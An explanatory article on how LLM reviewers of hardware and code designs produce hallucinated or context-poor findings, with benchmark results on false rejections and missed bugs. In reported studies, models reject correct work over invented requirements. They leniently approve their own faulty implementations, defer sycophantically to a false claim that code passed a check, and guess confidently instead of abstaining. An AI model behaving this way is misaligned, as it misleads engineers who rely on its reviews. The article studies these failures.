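# Hallucination and missing context in LLM design review, and how to check the reviews against expert ground truth

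## What is an LLM design review, and what counts as a wrong finding?

A design review checks a proposed design against its requirements, standards and intended use before anyone builds or releases it. Engineers review circuit boards, chip code, software, hazard analyses, safety arguments and user interfaces this way. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *formal design review* (2015) as an independent, documented examination that covers implied requirements as well as specified ones. For example, few specifications state that a chip's input must survive the voltage on its wire, but a reviewer has to check it. A reviewer looking for implied requirements can also invent one that the design never had.

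Engineers now give some of this work to large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in response to written instructions. A finding is any fault, hazard or concern that a reviewer, human or model, reports. Some of the models' findings identify real problems, but others describe faults that do not exist or give advice that ignores what the design is for.

Circuit boards are reviewed before manufacturing because mistakes are expensive to fix afterward. A board begins as a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between their pins. A programmer can often patch software after release, but a wrong connection on a finished board usually means a respin, a new manufacturing run. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRCY*, estimate that a respin costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks to months. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated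 Hardware Compatibility Verification...*, cite an average of 2.9 respins per project at $44,000 each, or about $128,000 a project. That average comes from a 2018 white paper by Mentor, a vendor of design software, and Dumont's team sells a review system. The two estimates agree on the order of magnitude, but both come from companies with an interest in the problem looking expensive.

Design software has long checked automatically for unconnected pins and short circuits. These checks cannot determine whether a connection agrees with the component's datasheet, where the manufacturer lists pin functions and limits. Someone has to read the datasheet to find out. A moderately complex board may have hundreds of components, and a single datasheet can exceed 100 pages. This amount of reading is much of the reason for giving the job to a language model.

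The engineer gives the LLM a prompt containing instructions, the design in a form the model can process, and ideally the requirements and datasheets. The model then writes its review one fragment of text at a time, using the prompt and patterns from its training data to compute which fragment is likely to come next. A sentence about a voltage limit may therefore come from the datasheet in the prompt or from other datasheets in the training data, and the reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

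The prompt determines the form of the answer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave each model a specification and one module of chip code, and required a verdict (correct, buggy or abstain), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Other prompts call for a list of findings. In an example from *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), the prompt calls for every double negative in a design document, and the model lists the sentences that contain one. A model can also return a score. In *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model graded other models' comments on code changes from 0, when the change supports every claim in the comment, to 4, when the claims have no support or contradict the change.

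### A 3.3 V signal and an input

Suppose a controller on a new board sends a 3.3 V signal to a chip that runs on a 1.8 V supply. The reviewer must decide whether the chip's input tolerates 3.3 V.

The answer depends on how the manufacturer built the input. Texas Instruments' support page *Can the input voltage (Vi) to my logic device be higher...* describes two main types. Some inputs contain a diode that leads from the pin to the chip's supply. When the signal rises above the supply voltage, current flows through this diode and can feed power back into the supply. A large enough current destroys the part. The datasheet for such a chip limits the input to the supply voltage or to 0.5 V above it, which here means 2.3 V at most, so the 3.3 V signal is a fault. Other inputs have no such diode, and their datasheets list a fixed limit whatever the supply voltage (6.5 V in the page's example),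 so the same wiring is sound.

Qiao and Dick wrote the check down as an explicit rule for SPI, a common data link between chips. Two conditions must hold:

- the sender's lowest "high" voltage ≥ the lowest voltage that the receiver accepts as "high"
- the sender's highest "high" voltage ≤ the highest voltage that the receiver accepts as "high"

Datasheets do not always list these values, so the rule includes fallbacks. The sender's supply voltage can stand in for its highest output. For the receiver, the first fallback is the top of the operating input range, and the second is the absolute maximum rating. The absolute maximum comes last because it is a limit for survival. According to a footnote in a Texas Instruments datasheet, these ratings do not imply that the chip works at such voltages. A careful reviewer of the 6.5 V chip would therefore also look up its recommended operating conditions,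 which this example assumes include 3.3 V.

For the board that uses the chip with the diode, a correct finding names the pin, the 3.3 V signal and the 2.3 V limit, and might propose a level translator (a part that converts between signal voltages) or a different chip. If the reviewer passes the board, it has missed a fault. A reviewer can easily make this mistake because the row above the input limit in the Texas Instruments table lists 7 V, the limit for the supply pin. A reviewer who takes the number from that row will approve the wiring.

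If the design instead uses the chip without the diode, the datasheet lists the input's limit as 6.5 V. A reviewer that still reports a limit of 2.3 V and says the signal will damage the input has produced a hallucinated finding, which is one that asserts a fault, requirement or fact that the design and its documents do not support. An engineer who does not open the datasheet has little reason to doubt the 2.3 V figure, because it would be right for a chip with the diode on the same supply.

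A context-poor finding is sound as general advice but wrong or useless for the design under review, because the reviewer didn't know or ignored the design's purpose, limits or surroundings. In the earlier example of the chip with the diode, the designer might have put a level translator on another sheet of the schematic. A reviewer that sees only one sheet might then recommend protecting 1.8 V inputs from 3.3 V signals, which the board already does. If the reviewer instead asserted that 3.3 V reaches the pin, the finding would count as hallucinated, because it would contain a false statement about the design.

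Abstention means declining to judge, for example because information is missing. If the prompt contains the schematic but neither the part number nor the datasheet of the second chip, its input could be of either type, and the justified answer is that the reviewer cannot decide without the input rating. The missing information is less obvious if the 1.8 V supply might switch off while the controller keeps running. Texas Instruments specifies leakage separately for this case, and the specification holds only when the supply is at 0 V, not when it is disconnected. A reviewer who does not know how the supply behaves should ask.

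*Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly describes abstention as refraining from answering when a question exceeds the model's knowledge or the available evidence. The grading prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts an explanation of why the model cannot answer, but not a single direct answer with no caveat. Abstaining is not always the safe choice. If the prompt includes the 6.5 V datasheet, a model that replies "cannot judge" withholds an answer that the documents settle. Mahmud let the models abstain but counted every abstention as an error, since simulation had already established which modules worked. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports the opposite failure. When questions lacked a proper answer, models often replied confidently instead of asking for clarification or expressing doubt. The models tested included GPT-4o,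 o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced.

### Where the border lies in practice

Real reviews contain both kinds of bad finding. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes an LLM that warned of a possible memory leak in a line of C++. The warning was false, because the line used a special form of the `new` operator that constructs an object in existing memory and allocates none. In another case the model recommended moving repeated code into a shared function. Removing repetition is usually good practice, but the code was a simple three-line fetch, and the advice was not useful there. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found the same two problems when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure or reliable. The models sometimes hallucinated, and some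 of their reviews were too generic to help the developers.

Researchers differ on which context-poor findings count as hallucinations. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues split each review comment into separate claims and compare every claim with the code change. They count a comment as hallucinated if any claim lacks full support, even if that claim is partly correct. In their example, a programmer changes how a program calls a service, and the comment warns of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input, although the change involves no database query. This fits the narrow sense of a hallucinated finding well enough, but they also instruct their grading model to count remarks that are irrelevant or outside the scope of the change, which includes some context-poor findings. A study with such a broad rule will report a higher hallucination rate than one that counts only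 false statements, even for the same reviews.

Invented requirements are a less visible kind of hallucination. A reviewer might reject the sound version of the board because "chips on different supplies must not connect directly". If no requirement or standard for this board contains such a ban, the finding is hallucinated even if every statement about the wiring is true. Jin and Chen (2026) studied models' judgments of short programs in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* and gave this error its own category, "Added Requirement". Mahmud also found it in chip code, where models rejected correct modules over rules about timing or reset style that were not in the specification.

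A reviewer can also reach the right verdict through a false finding. For example, it might reject the chip with the diode because its input "tolerates only 1.2 V". The board is faulty, but an engineer who acts on that number may choose the wrong remedy. Qiao and Dick therefore accept an answer only if the specification, the procedure and the conclusion are all correct. This rule catches errors like one they report, in which GPT-5.4, with whole datasheets in the prompt, combined the current rating of pins that tolerate 5 V with the voltage levels of 3.3 V pins.

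### Four outcomes and four rates

Counting a reviewer's errors requires knowing which designs are faulty. The expert reference, a set of answers that domain experts have built or approved, provides this information. When the reviewer labels each design only as faulty or not faulty, four outcomes are possible.

| The design is | The reviewer calls it | Outcome | With "faulty" as positive | With "correct" as positive |
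|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | faulty | caught fault | true positive | true negative |
| faulty | sound | false acceptance | false negative | false positive |
| sound | faulty | false rejection | false positive | false negative |
| sound | sound | correct approval | true negative | true positive |

The four rates follow from these counts:

- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all sound designs
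- false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all faulty designs
- precision = caught faults ÷ (caught faults + false rejections)
- recall = caught faults ÷ all faulty designs

If the reviewer never abstains, recall and the false acceptance rate add up to 1. High recall alone is weak evidence of a good reviewer, since a reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault but has a false rejection rate of 100%.

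Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose a reviewer has 90% recall and a 10% false rejection rate. On a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound connections, it catches 90 faults and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. On a board with 1,000 connections, 10 of them faulty, it catches 9 faults and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 8%. Many benchmarks pair each faulty design with a sound version, so half their items are faulty, a share that few real boards reach. The false rejection rate carries over from test to practice better than precision does, provided that the sound items in the test resemble the engineer's own.

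A review in the form of a list can contain one real fault and four hallucinated ones. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. Calculating a false rejection rate requires a fixed set of items to judge, such as every pin on the board, because nobody can count all the findings that the reviewer rightly left out of a list.

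The last two columns of the table matter when comparing papers, because papers differ on which class they call positive. Mahmud treats buggy code as positive, so rejecting a correct module is a false positive. Jin and Chen treat correct code as positive, so the same mistake is a false negative. They report a false negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. This means that GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. It missed 2.4% of the bugs, but a reader used to Mahmud's convention would think it missed a quarter of them. Precision and recall also change meaning. With correct code as positive, recall is the share of correct programs that the reviewer approves.

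## How often do LLM reviewers report faults that are not there?

Experts disagree about many designs, so the cleanest measurements of false findings come from designs that a computer can run, where simulation or a test suite determines whether the design works. In several of these experiments, the model separately judges a faulty and a sound version of the same design, so each experiment measures both false rejections and missed faults.

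### Short chip modules

Register-transfer level (RTL) code describes a chip as a set of registers, which store bits, and the logic that computes each register's value after the next clock tick. Engineers write it in languages such as Verilog, and software translates it into logic gates. A small mistake in the code can make an output change one tick late, which is hard to spot by reading.

Mahmud assembled 114 matched pairs of Verilog modules for RTLReviewBench. Both modules in a pair compile, share one specification and have the same inputs and outputs. Only the correct module passes its testbench, a program that feeds it inputs in simulation and compares the outputs with the expected values. In 17 pairs, engineers had inserted the fault in the buggy module by hand. In the other 97, the buggy module is a failed attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, to implement the specification.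 Zhu and Ranawat (2026) had collected those failures in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*

In November 2026, Mahmud gave 12 models the specification and one module at a time, after removing file names and comments that could reveal the answer. The models had no simulator and saw no sample reviews.

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Pairs with both verdicts right |
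|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 1.8% | 2.6% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 57.9% |
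| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 40.4% |

Together, the 12 models rejected correct modules 325 times (a false rejection rate of 24%) and missed 59 bugs (a false acceptance rate of 4%). Eleven of the models each missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the 59 misses.

Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B) produced two thirds of the false rejections, so the totals overstate how widespread the imbalance is. Claude Haiku 5.5 erred slightly the other way, with four missed bugs and two false rejections. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for both models' accuracy run from about 94% to 99%. Part of the spread comes from the prompt, which asked for the verdict before the reason.

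The differences between models matter most when bugs are rare. If 50 of 1,000 modules were buggy, then at the measured rates GPT-4.1 would flag 49 of them along with about 560 correct modules, so roughly one flag in twelve would be right. Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag 48 of the buggy modules and about 17 correct ones, so about three flags in four would be right.

Mahmud also set apart the 22 pairs on which at least half of the models misjudged one of the two modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best on these, judging both modules correctly in 77% of the pairs, while GPT-4.1 rejected 20 of the 22 correct modules. Because Mahmud selected the pairs using the errors of these same 12 models, the set is better suited to testing future models than to ranking these.

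Some wrongful rejections came from misapplied language rules. One module multiplies two 4-bit numbers by adding shifted copies of the first. Verilog widens that number to the eight bits of its destination before shifting it, so no bits are lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence, on the grounds that each shift cuts the copy off at four bits. Other models wrongly flagged legal constructs of SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog. Long designs with several blocks of clocked logic had the most rejections.

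Models also invented requirements. For example, Gemma 4 31B faulted a circuit that detects a bit pattern because its output lacked a pipeline stage, an extra register that delays a signal by one clock tick. The circuit did contain a bug, but elsewhere, and the correct version has no such stage either. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct module that contradicted its own specification, so 12 of the 325 false rejections were arguably right.

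### Short Python programs

Reviewers of ordinary software lean the same way. Jin and Chen paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 Python tasks from three public collections: HumanEval, MBPP (short beginner-level problems) and QuixBugs (classic algorithms with known defects). Under the plain yes-or-no prompt, the five models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
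|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 74.7% | 52.5% |

Even at the lowest rate in the table, the model rejected one in four correct programs. On HumanEval and MBPP, the same models accepted between 2% and 17% of the buggy programs. On QuixBugs, which was harder, Mistral Small accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

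These percentages can vary considerably between experiments. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) had already reported the pattern for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs under a plain yes-or-no prompt, compared with 26.2% in the 2026 experiment. On MBPP, its rate was about 36% both times. The model and tasks were the same, so the difference on HumanEval may have come from details such as the prompt wording or code layout. The direction of the error is therefore better established than its size. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

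Other prompts in the 2026 study also asked for a reason, and Jin and Chen sorted the resulting 4,190 wrongful rejections by the main objection. Four categories cover 87% of them:

- **Logic error (48.2%).** The model claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without naming an input on which it would fail.
- **Added requirement (14.1%).** The model invents a requirement.
- **Boundary error (13.2%).** The model claims that a limit is off by one, for example that "<" should be "≤", although the program has it right.
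- **Misread specification (11.7%).** The model overlooks or misunderstands something that the task does require.

Few of the wrongful rejections were complaints about style, speed or rounding, so most were claims that the program does the wrong thing, which a developer has to investigate before dismissing.

A requirement that the reviewer has added can be especially hard to dismiss. Suppose the task is to return all numbers that occur more than once in a list, and the program returns them in order of first appearance. A reviewer that answers "no, the result is not sorted" has described the program accurately, and running the program will confirm it. The mistake becomes clear only when someone rereads the task and sees that sorting isn't required. Asking for an input that produces a wrong result is usually enough to expose a false claim about the program's logic.

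It is sometimes unclear whether a reviewer has invented a requirement or interpreted the task reasonably. Jin and Chen caution that a reference solution may implement one of several behaviours that the task allows. Ambiguity may partly explain why all five models rejected the most programs on MBPP, where many task descriptions are a single sentence.

### Injected faults are easier to catch

Most of the buggy programs in the 2026 study contain injected faults, meaning that someone deliberately broke correct code. Researchers often build tests this way because it takes little effort and they know exactly where the fault is. Mahmud's data suggest that such tests make reviewers look better than they are.

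For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had both a real bug written by an LLM and a synthetic bug made by one small change to the correct module, such as a flipped comparison or a swapped operator. Each of the 12 models judged both versions, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. The models missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 synthetic ones (1.8%). The gap remains without Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, with 19 real and 5 synthetic bugs missed out of 462 each. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash missed more synthetic bugs (one) than real ones (none), and GPT-4.1 missed one of each.

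Mahmud tentatively suggests that a synthetic change leaves one visibly odd symbol in otherwise sound code, while an LLM writes its bugs into code that looks right throughout. The only bug that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed in the main test fits this explanation. The specification required stored values to change only on the clock edge, but the module also reset as soon as a reset signal arrived. Many working chips reset this way, so nothing in the code looks odd.

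The false rejection rate was similar in the two conditions (22.0% and 20.6%), as expected, since both used the same correct modules. An engineer can therefore roughly trust false rejection rates from tests with injected faults, but should assume that the miss rates from those tests are too low.

### Larger changes and newer models

RTLReviewBench leaves out much of what a reviewer faces at work. Its modules are 6 to 134 lines long, and the models had neither a simulator nor a surrounding project. The 97 designs with LLM-written bugs come from a public benchmark, VerilogEval, whose reference solutions may have been in the training data. The models did score higher on these than on the newer designs with hand-inserted faults, but the newer ones are also longer.

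Simulation is not fully reliable either. Zhu and Ranawat found that its results can differ substantially from those of formal equivalence checking, which compares two circuits mathematically. Almost all of the false alarms they traced came from reset behaviour and the first clock cycle. Mahmud removed six pairs because their failures came from the simulator, not the logic.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a software experiment from the same month, lifts some of these restrictions. It tested ten models released between May and September 2026 on changes to whole Python projects. The models had first worked as coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, to carry out requests drawn from the projects' histories. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta picked 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request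 by the same model. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers determined which implementations were correct.

Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told who had written them. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and they could abstain.

| Model | Correct implementations rejected | Wrong implementations accepted | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
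| Claude Fable 5 | 1.2% | 92.9% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2% | 94.4% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.2% | 90.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.8% | 88.9% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.5% | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.5% | 54.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 57.1% | 41.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

The finding that reviewers rarely miss bugs does not hold for larger changes. Seven of the ten models approved nearly every implementation, correct or not. The three GPT models rejected far more, but barely distinguished correct implementations from wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct implementations and about 60% of the wrong ones, so its rejection was almost no evidence of a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones, so its objections are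 worth checking, but its approval is weak evidence that the code works.

The origin of the faults probably explains part of the contrast with Mahmud's results. A coding agent submits work that it has assessed as complete, usually after its own tests have passed, so the wrong implementations contain mistakes that a strong model had already missed, whereas the bugs in the chip modules mostly came from an older, weaker model. The changes were also larger, and in half of the requests the developers' own solution altered at least 73 lines.

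The quality of the specifications may matter too. LLMs wrote them from the hidden tests, and three models checked that they covered what the tests check, but no human has reviewed them yet. Where a specification leaves something open, a strict reviewer may reject a choice that the tests allow. The GPT models' verdicts on their own work are consistent with this. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own incorrect implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

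In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications that it had written itself for competitive programming problems. A formal specification is a mathematically exact statement of what a program must do. Test cases identified 336 of the specifications as good and 191 as bad. GPT-5.3-Codex rejected 26 of the good ones (8%) and accepted 49 of the bad ones (26%). Leniency toward its own work may also explain why false acceptance was its main error.

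Reviewers that could run code still made errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of the reviews, and the error rates in those reviews were within two points of the overall figures. Like the written objections, the tests sometimes faulted correct code. When four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, the developers' correct implementation passed 56% of the suites by Claude Fable 5, 42% of those by GLM-5.2, 36% of those by Kimi K3 and 30% of those by GPT-5.6.

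*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the same strictness in smaller models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their test suites caught at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected fewer than 5% of the other correct solutions, so most of the wrongful rejections came from suites that failed even the reference solution. A single wrong expected value is enough to make a suite do this. A failing test written by the reviewer can therefore be a hallucinated finding.

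Some rejections of sound work identify real weaknesses. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), eight models from five providers reviewed scientific code, including 47 submissions with a planted defect and 69 controls without one. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. Three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, with 113 such rejections together. In every one, they judged the accompanying tests inadequate, and most of these objections named real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Each rejection still used up one of the five submissions that the pipeline allows and required another review. A false rejection rate counts such objections together with invented faults, and separating the two requires reading the findings.

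## Why does a model return a finding when there is nothing to find?

Mahmud had Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 review every chip module five times, with some randomness in their output. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong verdict five times on 28 of the 228 modules and gave mixed verdicts on only 16. Asking again would remove most false findings if they were random slips, but errors this repeatable suggest causes in the models' training or in what the prompt requires of them.

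### Training and grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which covers hallucination in general and traces it to two stages of a model's development. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every document is correct. Their proof compares producing statements with classifying them. A model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. On a mix of half valid and half false statements, this classifier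 makes some share of mistakes, and that share sets a lower bound:

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The ratio is also small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. A pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

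Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For such facts, the share of false answers should be at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The input limit of an obscure chip, printed in a single datasheet, is more like a birthday in this respect.

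A reviewer can also be wrong about material that is in the prompt. In the preprint's example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts one. V3 lacked a procedure for counting the letters rather than a fact about the word. The models that misapplied Verilog's bit-width rules with a whole module in the prompt may also have lacked a procedure.

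Developers use later training to remove such errors, but they judge the results mainly by benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

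Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

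If a model assigns a finding a 30% chance of being real and wrong answers carry no penalty (t = 0), reporting it earns 0.3 points on average and staying silent earns 0, so the model should report it. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and reporting earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) Even a mild penalty, anything above about 0.43 points, would make abstaining the better choice for this finding.

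Kalai and colleagues studied factual questions, so applying their argument to design review is an inference. It fits a list of findings well, because if a grader counts the real faults and ignores the false ones, extra guesses can raise the score but never lower it. The argument fits less well when the model must choose between "faulty" and "sound", since a model that assigns a 30% probability to a fault will score best on accuracy by answering "sound". Rewarding guesses can explain why reviewers seldom abstain, but not why so many of their wrong guesses are "faulty".

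LLM reviewers seldom abstain. Mahmud's prompt allowed it, yet none of the 12 models abstained in more than 2,700 reviews in the main test. They had little need to, since they had the full specification and module. But GPT-4.1 judged 30% of the modules wrongly and never abstained.

Telling a model the scoring rule helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a statement of the rule. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, the statement raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models averaged below zero even with the rule stated, although they would have scored zero by abstaining every time. They were too confident in their answers for the threshold to work as intended.

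### How the request tilts the verdict

The wording of a request can change the verdict on the same design. Jin and Chen compared three prompts in their 2026 experiment. One asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program. These are the shares of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected:

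| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about ten points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small, asking for an explanation slightly lowered the rate, and only asking for a fix raised it. GPT-4o's rate had also climbed in an earlier experiment in 2025, from 47.6% to 78.0% to 89.0% across the same three kinds of prompt.

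Jin and Chen suspect that asking a model to justify and repair a program leads it to treat the program as needing repair. This is plausible because the second and third steps of the longest prompt both begin "If your answer was NO", so most of its instructions concern faulty programs. But one-sided wording cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o's false rejections had already more than doubled with the middle prompt, a neutral request to explain why the code did or did not meet the requirement.

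A prompt's wording can also push a model toward approval. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), changing only the wording flipped between 40% and 72% of two models' decisions about code smells, which are signs of poor structure in a program. When the prompt falsely stated that the code had already passed an automatic check, the models tended to agree, and for some smells they found none of the real cases.

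In 2025, Jin and Chen tried to counter the bias with a two-phase prompt. The model first listed what the requirement obliged the program to do, then marked each obligation as satisfied or not before giving a verdict, without proposing a fix. With this prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate fell from 47.6% to 28.0% on HumanEval but rose from 36.3% to 51.7% on MBPP. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all three task collections and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. In another version, the model described what the program should do and what it did, then compared the descriptions. That reduced GPT-4o's rate to 14.6% on HumanEval, and GPT-4o also improved on the other collections.

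These gains are hard to interpret because the 2025 experiment contained only correct programs, so a prompt that made the models more lenient toward everything would have produced the same improvement. The new prompts also changed several things at once, dropping the fix, making the model restate the requirement and moving the verdict to the end.

### Verdict first or reason first

Mahmud's main test asked for the verdict before the reason. A separate "reason-first" variant reversed the order and also told the model to trace signals, operators and timing step by step. This variant raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B by 11 to 16 points. To find out which change was responsible, Mahmud tested each change on its own with these three models.

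In the table, each model's cell contains the share of correct modules rejected, followed by the share of buggy modules accepted.

| Answer format | Mean change in accuracy | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | (baseline) | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
| Verdict, then tracing | −1.3 points | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
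| Short reason, then verdict | +7.9 points | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Tracing, then verdict | +13.2 points | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

All three models did better when they gave the reason before the verdict, even when the reason was short. Tracing before the verdict gave the best results. Tracing after it roughly tripled the length of the answers and brought no improvement on average.

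The likely mechanism is that each new fragment depends on the text before it, so a reason can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first. In 15 replies, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4 31B, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. When the reason came first, the models judged all 15 cases correctly.

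Mahmud picked the three models because they had gained the most, so their average gain overstates what other reviewers would gain. Accuracy in the other nine configurations changed by −1.3 to +4.8 points, too little to rule out chance. Several of them already reason privately before they answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a similar divide among models that grade other models' answers. Removing the reasoning before the verdict generally hurt performance on easier comparisons. On harder ones, it often hurt weaker models substantially, while a few of the strongest did as well as before or slightly better.

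Early commitment is not the only cause of false rejections, since o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b both reason before answering and still rejected about 15% of the correct modules.

The order of the answer may explain why Mahmud's experiment seems to conflict with Jin and Chen's, in which asking for an explanation made GPT-4o worse. All three of Jin and Chen's 2026 prompts asked for the verdict first. The request for an explanation and a fix was already in the prompt when GPT-4o wrote its verdict, so it could make the model stricter, but the explanation itself came too late to correct a mistake. Tracing after the verdict also made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini slightly stricter in Mahmud's test, although the change was small enough to be due to chance.

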